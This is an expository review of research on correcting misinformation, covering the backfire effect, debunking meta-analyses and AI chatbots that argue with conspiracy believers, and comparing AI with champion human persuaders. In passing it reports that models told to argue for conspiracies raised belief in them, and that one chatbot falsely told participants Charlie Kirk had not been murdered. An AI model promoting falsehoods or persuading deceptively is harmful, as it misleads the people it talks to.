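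### Fifty-two issues without backfire

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They recruited more than 10,100 people for five experiments and corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing polarised topics where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. An early draft covered 36 issues and found backfire on only one, the Iraqi weapons (Poynter, 2016).

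People on both sides of politics responded to the facts. *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), from the psychology blog Mind Hacks, reports that corrections significantly improved people's beliefs on 85% of issues for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives. Corrections worked slightly less well on people who shared the politics of whoever had made the false claim.

Nyhan and Reifler later ran a study with Wood and Porter. They corrected a claim Donald Trump had made about crime, and belief in it fell whichever candidate the participants supported. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan wrote that later research showed backfire effects to be "extremely rare in practice". He pointed out that only two of the five original experiments had found one (the 2010 paper mentions the fifth only in a footnote). He added that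 journalists had turned this finding into a general rule that facts don't change minds.

Backfire may still happen when readers distrust the correction. For *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) wrote news stories about invented events, such as a football club dropping its star player. Some readers were told that the reason was not a failed drug test, although nobody had told them that it was. A denial like this could plant the idea it denies, but in two experiments it did not, either immediately or a week later. For a third experiment, they chose stories in which readers would doubt the correction. The evidence there was mixed, so it gives only weak support to the idea that distrust leads to backfire.

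### How a noisy question can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, suspected that several teams had reported this rare effect because of how they measured beliefs. Many studies measured a belief with a single question, and people's answers to a single question can vary a good deal from day to day. In the studies they reviewed, backfire appeared on 37% of the measures that used one question and 8% of those that combined several. The subgroups that showed backfire also differed between studies, with Republicans in one and people worried about vaccine side effects in another. A researcher who checks enough subgroups will find some whose belief in the false claim rose by chance.

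Regression to the mean can produce the same illusion. Suppose a woman would usually rate a claim at 4 out of 10, but on the day of the experiment she happens to answer 2. The experimenters correct the claim, and three weeks later she rates it at 3. The correction seems to have raised her belief by a point. But without it she would probably have gone back to 4, so the correction lowered her belief by a point.

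This can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's result, because they asked each student only once and compared students who had read the correction with others who hadn't. Chance in a small group is the more likely explanation.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea directly in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims, some important, such as one about the cause of the gender pay gap, and some trivial, such as the claim that Marmite contains meat. Half the participants read a correction after each claim. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later, so the researchers could measure how much ratings drifted without a correction.

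No claim backfired more among people who had read the corrections than among those who hadn't. Apparent backfire was most common on the claims that people rated least consistently (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73). It was not more common on claims that people thought important or believed strongly, as it should have been if they were defending their worldview. However, the participants were ordinary online survey-takers, and the researchers note that they did not seek out extreme conspiracy believers, such as QAnon followers.

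### How much a correction changes belief

A dispute over statistics has made corrections look weaker than they are. In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, on attempts to debunk false claims about science. They concluded that these attempts were, on average, not successful. After some fixes to the data, the average effect was d = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Here d is the difference between two groups as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a d of 0.4 is a difference of 10 points.

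Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the average combined how much corrections reduce belief with how much of the misinformation's influence remains. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to judging a diet. Someone who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five has had some success, and it would make no sense to average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet did nothing. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 30 if they have never heard it, 70 if they have, and 50 if they have heard it along with a correction. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than if they had never heard the claim. The meta-analysis counted the first kind of result as positive and the second as negative, so here they would average to zero.

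Chan and Albarracin (2025) say in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they never claimed corrections had no effect. They used "debunking" to mean eliminating a false belief, so an average of zero meant that corrections removed as much of the belief as they left. They estimate the effect of corrections alone at d = 0.39 (95% CI 0.28 to 0.50), but they also found signs that researchers leave studies in which corrections failed unpublished, which would make this estimate too high.

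Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original code and got the same main results, but rerunning the code can't show whether the two kinds of effect belong in one average. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much. The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. People who read a correction usually believe the false claim less than they would without the correction, but more than if they had never heard the claim.

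How much a correction reduces belief in a false claim depends partly on what the correction contains. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. Brief comments from other social media users do much less. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, an experiment with 3,000 people, such comments slightly reduced belief in false claims in Brazil and India, though the reductions were often not statistically significant. The effect was even smaller in the United Kingdom.

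### How long the effect lasts

The political scientist Alexander Coppock and his colleagues ran eight experiments on fact-checks during the 2020 US election campaign, with 17,629 participants, whom they questioned again later. Their 2023 article contained several errors that made the effects seem to last longer than they did. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lists the corrected figures.

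| Effect of a fact-check | Article | Errata |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on belief left after one week | 66% | 49% |
| Share left after more than two weeks | 50% | 34%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Change in feelings about the people and institutions concerned, on a 0–100 scale | less than 0.25 points | 0.80 points |

So about half of the effect was gone within a week. It is unclear how much lasted beyond that, because the researchers followed only six issues for longer. The effect hardly faded on one of them, a claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children, but it could no longer be distinguished from zero on each of the other five. The confidence interval for the average share of the effect that remained runs from slightly below zero to 76%, so we can't tell from these data whether a typical correction disappears within a few weeks or mostly survives.

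Some of the fading is probably ordinary forgetting. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that corrections reduced false beliefs for longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because this helped people recognise later that the headline had been corrected. Forgetting a correction is different from resisting it, and a reminder might restore the effect.

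Outside the laboratory, people also keep hearing the false claim. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the rumour that he was born abroad. Nyhan reports that more Americans then believed he was born in the United States, but that by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. He attributes this to the correction's effect fading and to politicians and media repeating the rumour. Many people never see a correction. Of the Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website in the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check.

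### Accepting the correction and keeping the vote

People may accept a correction without changing their opinion of the person who made the claim. Swire (later Swire-Thompson), Berinsky and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Processing political misinformation*. In November 2015, when Trump was one of many candidates for the Republican nomination, they showed 1,776 Americans four true and four false statements he had made, including the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 10, read a short explanation of whether it was true, and rated it again either immediately or a week later.

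The sample included 323 Republicans who were inclined to vote for Trump. They believed his false statements less after reading the corrections, and although some of the belief came back within a week, it stayed below its starting level. But their reported likelihood of voting for him fell only slightly, and it fell just as much when the experimenters had presented the statements without naming Trump, so the corrections were probably not the reason.

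This was a mild test of their loyalty because the participants learned that Trump had been right as often as he had been wrong, and a voter who likes a candidate's position on taxes or immigration may reasonably care little about four mistakes. Coppock and his colleagues found a similar gap with other claims. Fact-checks changed factual beliefs roughly thirteen times as much as feelings about the people and institutions involved.

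Nyhan suggests several reasons for the gap. People may accept a fact and interpret it to suit their side, for example by agreeing that the economy is doing badly but blaming the other party. Often they also believed the false claim because it fitted what they already thought of the candidate, so correcting it removes very little of the support for their attitude.

In a second experiment, with 960 people, Swire and colleagues attributed the same explanations to Democrats, to Republicans or to a non-partisan fact-checking website. The attribution had little effect on how much people changed their beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler had likewise found no difference between articles labelled as coming from Fox News and from the *New York Times*. The labels should have made more difference if trust matters as much as some theories of belief imply, but the name of a party or newspaper is a poor substitute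 for a person whose judgement someone relies on, and Nyhan and Reifler thought their readers might hardly have noticed the label.

### Persuasion in parallel and motivated reasoning

Coppock argues that when people with opposing views receive the same information, they tend to move in the same direction and by similar amounts. He calls this "persuasion in parallel", which is also the title of his book on the subject. For example, if supporters of the death penalty rate it at 80 out of 100 and opponents at 20, evidence that it doesn't deter murder might lower both ratings by 5 points, to 75 and 15. The evidence has persuaded both groups a little, but they are still 60 points apart, so someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that it had persuaded nobody.

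The rival view is that people engage in motivated reasoning, judging evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, whose work Nyhan and Reifler built on, held that people seek out evidence for their own side and argue against the rest. In a classic 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and his colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies for and against it. Each side found the studies that agreed with it more convincing, and the two sides' views ended up further apart. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people reason this way to protect their group identity, and that liberals and conservatives do it equally. He found that the tendency was stronger in people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. If he is right, clever believers are the hardest to persuade, because they are better at finding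 counterarguments.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Someone can think an unwelcome study is badly done and still become slightly less sure of their opinion after reading it, so biased ratings of evidence don't prove that beliefs move apart. Lord's participants also had studies on both sides and could favor the ones they agreed with, whereas a single fact-check supports only one side.

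Guess and Coppock (2020) looked for backlash against unwelcome information in three large survey experiments, and Nyhan cites their work as evidence that opposing groups often shift their views in parallel. Guess and Coppock discuss an older theory of public opinion in which people who follow politics closely know enough to avoid or resist messages from the other side, while people who pay no attention never hear them. Experiments can't capture this avoidance, because the researchers show everyone the message. Coppock's account of how people respond to corrections they have read and Taber and Lodge's account of what people choose to read could therefore both be right.

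There is strong evidence that corrections usually move opposing groups in the same direction, but weaker evidence that they move them equally far. In three of the five original backfire experiments, corrections worked best on people whose politics they suited. Wood and Porter found that liberals and conservatives moved significantly on similar percentages of issues, but those percentages don't show how far each group moved.

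Kahan can also point to climate change, where Americans with the most scientific knowledge are the most divided. Nyhan's alternative explanation is that well-informed people know better what their own side thinks and follow its lead. They would not need to be especially good at explaining evidence away.

### Correcting one claim at a time

All these experiments tested separate claims, and a worldview does not depend equally on all of its claims. Nyhan and Reifler's two Iraq experiments hint at why this matters. The researchers asked many of the students whether Bush had been right to invade. Among conservatives who read the correction, the correlation between their answers and belief in the weapons was 0.72 in 2005 but only 0.10 in 2006. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that conservatives, like the Bush administration, had by then found other reasons to support the war. If so, their support no longer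 depended on the weapons, and they could accept that there had been none. The groups were small, and the wording of the test had also changed, so this is only one possible reading.

On that reading, corrections may succeed partly because little else depends on the claim being corrected. Someone can learn that Marmite is made from yeast and live exactly as before. But a creationist who accepts that the earth is billions of years old has to rethink how to read scripture, and perhaps what to tell their children. An encouraging average over many claims could therefore be almost no evidence that corrections work on the few claims central to a person's worldview.

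The corrections were also short and identical for everyone. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2022 experiments, each correction was about 60 words long. The researchers had to guess what would persuade a typical believer, although people may hold the same false belief for quite different reasons. A participant who thought of an objection the correction didn't cover had no one to raise it with.

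## Experiments in which AI argues with conspiracy believers

A chatbot can answer objections that a printed correction leaves out. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether this would change the minds of about 2,000 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. Among those who argued with the chatbot, confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down two months later, though most of them still thought the theory was probably true. Later experiments suggest that the chatbot persuades people mainly by giving them facts, and that it persuades them less when the belief matters a great deal to them.

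### The 2024 experiments

Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics they argue with. A language model can draw on a vast amount of information and reply to the reasons a particular person gives.

The researchers ran two experiments to see whether this would help. Each participant described a theory and their evidence for it. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence. Some participants then argued with the AI about the theory for three rounds. The researchers gave the AI these participants' reasons and ratings and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the theory. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as their experiences with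 firefighters. Everyone then rated the same sentence again, and people in the first experiment also rated it after ten days and after two months.

The researchers told participants they would be talking to an AI. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and the AI's replies were often hundreds of words long. The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone whose first rating was below 50 or who said the one-sentence summary was inaccurate.

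Rand gave The Wall Street Journal an example of the AI's arguments. People who think the 9/11 attacks were an inside job often point out that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel beams. But steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall. It loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, which the fires in the towers reached.

In the first experiment, people who argued with the AI lost 21% of their initial confidence, compared with 1% for those who chatted about something else. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second experiment, the groups lost 19% and 3%, and the difference was 12.3 points. The AI reduced belief in nearly every kind of theory, including theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points) and about COVID-19 (11.8 points).

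A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The AI also seems to have had less success against theories that were correct. About one participant in eighty named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, and their confidence did not fall significantly. With so few people the estimate is very rough, though it differed significantly from the result for the other theories. The AI's honesty depended on its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models told to argue for a conspiracy theory can also raise belief in it.

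The design and the result were both new. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, an outside re-analysis, Dollman (2025) called the design a very important advance in method because earlier research on corrections mostly had to use fixed texts.

### How many people stopped believing

In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended below the scale's midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the others. So nearly three quarters of those who argued with the AI still thought the theory at least as likely to be true as false. Journalists have sometimes missed this. The Wall Street Journal introduced its interview with Rand by saying most participants had changed their minds, which is true only if becoming somewhat less sure counts as changing one's mind.

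Those who became less sure mostly stayed that way, with average confidence ten days and two months later within a point of its level right after the conversation. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original ratings, the debunking group was still 12.7 points lower than the control group. Political fact-checks, by contrast, lose about half of their effect on belief within a week. Costello and colleagues take this difference in persistence as a sign that participants had thought the arguments through, because careful thought tends to produce lasting changes of opinion.

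The change also spread to theories that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group, and the gap between the groups was still 5.3 points after two months. This suggests that people had done more than change their answer to one question. But the effect on other theories was much smaller than on the one they had argued about, so the AI had not removed a general tendency to see conspiracies.

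There is less evidence about behaviour. The second experiment measured only what people said they intended to do. Those who had argued with the AI said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but few participants had been willing to begin with.

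### Errors in the data, and the correction

In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the article, warned readers about the article's data. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the published analysis did not follow the screening rules the article described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data file. The authors investigated after learning that some of their figures were hard to reproduce, then sent the journal a corrected analysis.

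In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the article's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Proper screening left 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses use the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who gave ratings both before and after the conversation. The original article had counted 2,190 people. The average fall in belief is still about 20%, and the effect still lasts for two months.

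The authors say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and rough size. The more detailed figures, such as the 16.8 points and the 27.4%, come from the original article, and their exact values may have changed slightly.

New experiments are better evidence of whether the same thing would happen to a new group of people, which cleaning up a data file can't show. Nyhan, whose work with Reifler had made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

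### Antisemitic theories and election denial

Conspiracy theories about Jews have lasted for centuries and often go with prejudice, so a few facts might have been expected to change them less than theories about the moon landing, which someone can drop without changing much else. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 American adults who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants argued with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others talked to it about working from home. A third group only read that researchers had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

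The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. Rand described one participant who said that Jews control the media. The AI listed major media companies that Jews did not own. The participant answered that Jews at least ran Facebook and Instagram, and the AI explained that the parent company, Meta, is publicly traded and has institutional investors and a board of directors. The participant's confidence in the conspiracy theory fell from 89 to 20.

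Prejudice itself changed less. On average, the conversation made no significant difference to how favourably participants rated Jews. But among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose 7.3 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. The AI was somewhat less effective with participants who believed antisemitic theories most strongly or disliked Jews the most.

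About a month later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was now 70.3, so four fifths of the fall remained. However, the control group's ratings had also drifted down, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of each person's immediate change lasted. A simple comparison between the groups still showed a significant effect on belief, but no longer on attitudes to Jews among participants who had disliked them.

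Election denial is a test of party loyalty. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run before the 2024 US election with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. The AI's arguments left them less confident in claims of fraud than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was false did. Confidence fell most among the participants who had been surest of fraud. This is encouraging, but they also had the most room to fall, and regression to the mean could have added to the drop.

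### Theories about events a few days old

An AI can answer a claim about 9/11 because investigators and journalists spent years collecting evidence about it, but nobody has done this work in the first days after a shooting. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could still persuade believers. They recruited 472 believers in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025.

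Both events were too recent to be in the training data of the models, two versions of Google's Gemini, so the researchers gave the models a list of confirmed facts, rumours that others had already disproved, and open questions. Even so, in 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of those participants were among the 1,042 believers, and excluding them made no real difference to the results.

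Arguing with the AI lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points in the experiment after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points in the one after the Kirk shooting, compared with a control group who chatted with the AI about pets. It also raised trust in the official account of Kirk's murder, but not of the Trump shooting, where officials had not yet found a motive and there was hardly an official account to trust. Believers in these experiments were often only moderately sure. When so little is known, an honest arguer should aim for little more than moving them towards "uncertain".

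Costello and colleagues also checked whether the conversations made people more careful about the next event. After a second gunman tried to kill Trump two months later, people who had argued with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no significant difference to what people later believed about a shooting at a church in Michigan. It seemed to lower belief in popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but when the researchers adjusted for who came back to answer, the effect shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

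Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), an independent team in the Netherlands and Germany, studied a subject closer to people's own lives. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, they recruited British and American people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and had them argue about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, confidence fell by 7.1 points, and about 12% ended below the midpoint, less than half the share in the 2024 experiment. Confidence rose by 0.8 points in the control group.

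| Experiment | Theories | Chatbot | Fall compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Participant's choice | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 points |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Participant's choice | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 points |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 points |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 points |
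| Costello and colleagues | Trump shooting | Gemini Pro 1.5 | 7.0 points |
| Costello and colleagues | Kirk shooting | Gemini Pro 2.5 | 7.5 points |

The effect is in the same direction in every experiment, across different models and subjects. It is harder to say why its size varies, because the experiments also differed in how they recruited participants, how they identified believers and how long the conversations lasted.

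### Taking away the facts

All these conversations combined facts with sympathy, questions and patience, any of which might have changed people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tried to separate their effects by running eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people. Belief still fell when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they asked participants to debate it. It also fell when the AI kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version with no detectable effect was the one in which the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

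Most participants who felt persuaded credited the AI's evidence and reasoning. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, but this explanation agrees with the experimental results. The AI also had more effect on people who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking, as one would expect if they were weighing what it told them.

Belief also fell in the conversations about the Trump shooting, even though the AI had few facts to give. The researchers sorted the AI's sentences by type and found that it relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed how little anyone knew yet, asked questions that invited reflection, or encouraged people to rely on credible sources. But pointing out that nobody has produced evidence for a plot also gives people a reason to doubt it, so the AI could argue rationally without being able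 to prove what had happened. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so their counts can't show which ones reduced belief.

Another approach is to let believers find the weak points in their theories themselves. In street epistemology, which began with people interviewing strangers in public places, the questioner asks how sure someone is of a belief and whether their reasons justify being that sure. Researchers have built a "street epistemologist" chatbot that asks conspiracy believers about their uncertainties instead of supplying facts. Believers who talked to it became less sure of their theories, but so did believers whom the researchers asked to reflect on their beliefs without a chatbot. This suggests that the reflection mattered more than the AI.

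This is hard to reconcile with the failed version of the debunking conversation. The most likely explanation is that the two chatbots were doing different things. The one in *Just the Facts* tried to persuade people without evidence, whereas the street epistemologist had people look for gaps in their own evidence. Questions also have limits, because someone who believes the point about jet fuel and steel beams may reflect on it for a long time without discovering how steel behaves at 1,100 degrees.

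### Taking away the tailoring, or the politeness

The antisemitism experiment shows why one standard answer would miss most believers. Rabb and colleagues collected the claims that 112 participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians with other peoples. Most of these claims (60%) were each made by only one participant, so someone writing a leaflet could not have foreseen most of them.

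In the Trump and Kirk experiments, some participants read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event instead of talking to the AI. The list lowered belief by only about one point, and the conversation lowered it by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did. Part of the difference may be due to the AI tailoring its arguments to each person. But a conversation also holds people's attention and lets them answer back, and this comparison can't separate these effects.

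Tailoring an argument to a person's values seems to add nothing. In one version of the election experiments, the AI chose facts that addressed the particular claim each Republican had made. In another, it also tried to fit its arguments to the person's values. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. If party loyalty had kept these voters' belief in place, one might have expected an appeal to their values to help.

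Politeness makes a limited difference to how well the AI persuades people once a conversation has begun. Rand told the newspaper about experiments, not yet written up, in which the AI was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. The condescending version was somewhat less effective when people knew they were talking to an AI, but just as effective when they thought they were talking to an expert. Condescension did make people less interested in talking to that expert, so someone who hopes to persuade a relative over many conversations still has good reason to be polite.

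### Whether people must know that it is a machine

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give way more easily to a machine, since it has no political allegiance and conceding to it may be less embarrassing. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but the AI wrote all the messages. What participants were told made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. Because every participant argued with the AI, there was no control group, and some of both falls may be ordinary drift in the ratings.

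Ballot and colleagues found that an AI reduced confidence in COVID-19 theories more when participants thought it was human, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They told some participants that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theories then fell by 13.8 points compared with the control group, nearly twice as much as when people knew they were talking to an AI. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds.

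The researchers suggest that people trust AI less about health, and that opinion of chatbots may have worsened between the two experiments. A design flaw may also have contributed. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left a more trusting group than average, but they did not filter the group who knew about the AI in the same way.

In the 2024 experiments, the AI also had more effect on people who trusted AI and institutions more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who were led to see a model as biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise. These findings fit the theories that people judge an argument partly by its source. But the researchers' statistical model for the 2024 experiments estimates that even people with minimal trust in AI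 lowered their confidence by about 10 points. That is more than a believer should move if he thinks the source is almost certainly hostile. One possible reason is that some arguments don't need much trust. For example, anyone who has seen a blacksmith at work knows that hot steel bends well before it melts.

None of these experiments shows that the AI's arguments were superhuman, because none compared them with those of skilled human debunkers under the same conditions. The "humans" in these experiments were the same AI, presented as human. Boissin and colleagues think a person who could produce the same facts as calmly would do equally well, but they doubt that many people could.

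### Paid volunteers, polite answers and dropouts

The participants had signed up to take surveys for money and argued with a chatbot because that was the task, whereas a committed believer at home can just leave the conversation. Costello and colleagues accept that many entrenched believers would probably never start one. One participant in the 2024 experiments, a believer in the Illuminati, called the AI's reply "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense". This suggests that some believers would welcome a good answer, though it can't show how many would look for one. Rand's team has put a debunking chatbot on the social network Bluesky, where it checks posts that users tag. Readers may then see a correction they did not ask for, but they don't have the conversation that seems to change people's minds.

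Some participants may also have lowered their ratings to please the researchers, whose wishes were easy to guess, but this is unlikely to explain most of the effect. If it did, the bare warning in the antisemitism experiment should have worked nearly as well as the conversation, since it made the researchers' opinion clear, but the warning lowered belief by only about 4 points. People might feel more obliged to give ground after a long, patient discussion than after reading a sentence. However, in *Just the Facts*, ratings did not fall among participants who had a full conversation with an AI that could not use counterevidence. Politeness also would not easily explain why the ratings that did fall were still low two months later.

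Dropouts could cause a different error, because if people annoyed by the AI leave before the final question, those who remain will look more persuadable than the whole group was. This can't have mattered much in the 2024 experiments, because fewer than 2% of the first experiment's participants left partway through. In the experiment after the Trump shooting, however, 32 people left the debunking conversation, compared with three who left the chat about pets and none of those given the list of facts. The researchers counted all of them as not having changed their minds. They also worked out how small the effect could be if the dropouts had been the hardest people to persuade. Under that assumption, the debunking conversation still had an advantage over the chat about pets, but its advantage over the list of facts became uncertain.

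Far more people dropped out of Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 43% of those who were told they were talking to an AI and 48% of those who thought they were talking to an expert. The finding that the label makes no difference also holds if the dropouts did not change their minds, but an experiment that loses nearly half its participants provides little evidence about believers in general.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote nearly all of this research, which makes the work at Dartmouth and the European experiment on COVID-19 especially useful.

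### How much the beliefs mattered to their holders

Ballot and colleagues raise the more basic concern that the 2024 experiments may have tested many opinions that their holders had never depended on. The most common subject, which about 15% of participants chose, was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. It happened more than sixty years ago, and a person can easily change their mind about it. Only about 8% chose a theory about health.

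The way the researchers found believers is another reason to doubt how committed they were. In the first experiment, 72% of the people who completed the opening questions qualified as believing a conspiracy theory, more than earlier estimates for the American public would suggest. These people had just rated a list of 15 theories, which may have put one in their minds, though the share was still 65% when the researchers dropped the list in the second experiment. Some participants were surely committed, but others may have offered the best theory they could think of because the survey asked for one.

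Costello and colleagues asked participants how important the theory was to their understanding of the world. The AI had less effect on people who rated the theory as more important. Among those who gave the highest rating, the AI still lowered belief by 5.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be close to zero or not far below the average. A second estimation method gave a typical fall of about 10 points for this group. The results for COVID-19 theories, at 7 to 8 points, lie between these two estimates.

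Argument appears to have less effect, but still some, on beliefs that are important to a person's worldview. But even the highest importance rating on a survey is only modest evidence of commitment. Costello and colleagues did not test people who take part in conspiracy groups or attend their events, and who might lose friends if they gave up the belief.

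## How far the most persuasive AI systems move people, and whether truth matters

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human arguers, which the debunking experiments had not done. The AI systems out-persuaded professional canvassers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and champion debaters. They moved people's views on UK policies by about 13 points out of 100, but only about 2 points of that shift remained months later. Other experiments found that AI can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it can lower it, so people who change their minds may be responding to evidence or only to something that looks like evidence.

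### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated how far they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was a human or an AI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

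The AI systems were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with instructions to persuade people by giving them information.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey-takers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
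| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Even so, no human in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI. The most persuasive human, a debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

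Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. Some of those who switched may have only just crossed the middle of the scale, so the figure reflects how mild some of the opposition was as well as how well the AI argued.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Giving cost them a small amount of real money, unlike moving a slider. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

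### What happened when the researchers slowed the AI down

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by making changes for both the debaters and the AI.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters. A training tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of training, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims. But they moved people only 1.0 point further than before, a difference that could be due to chance, and the AI still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

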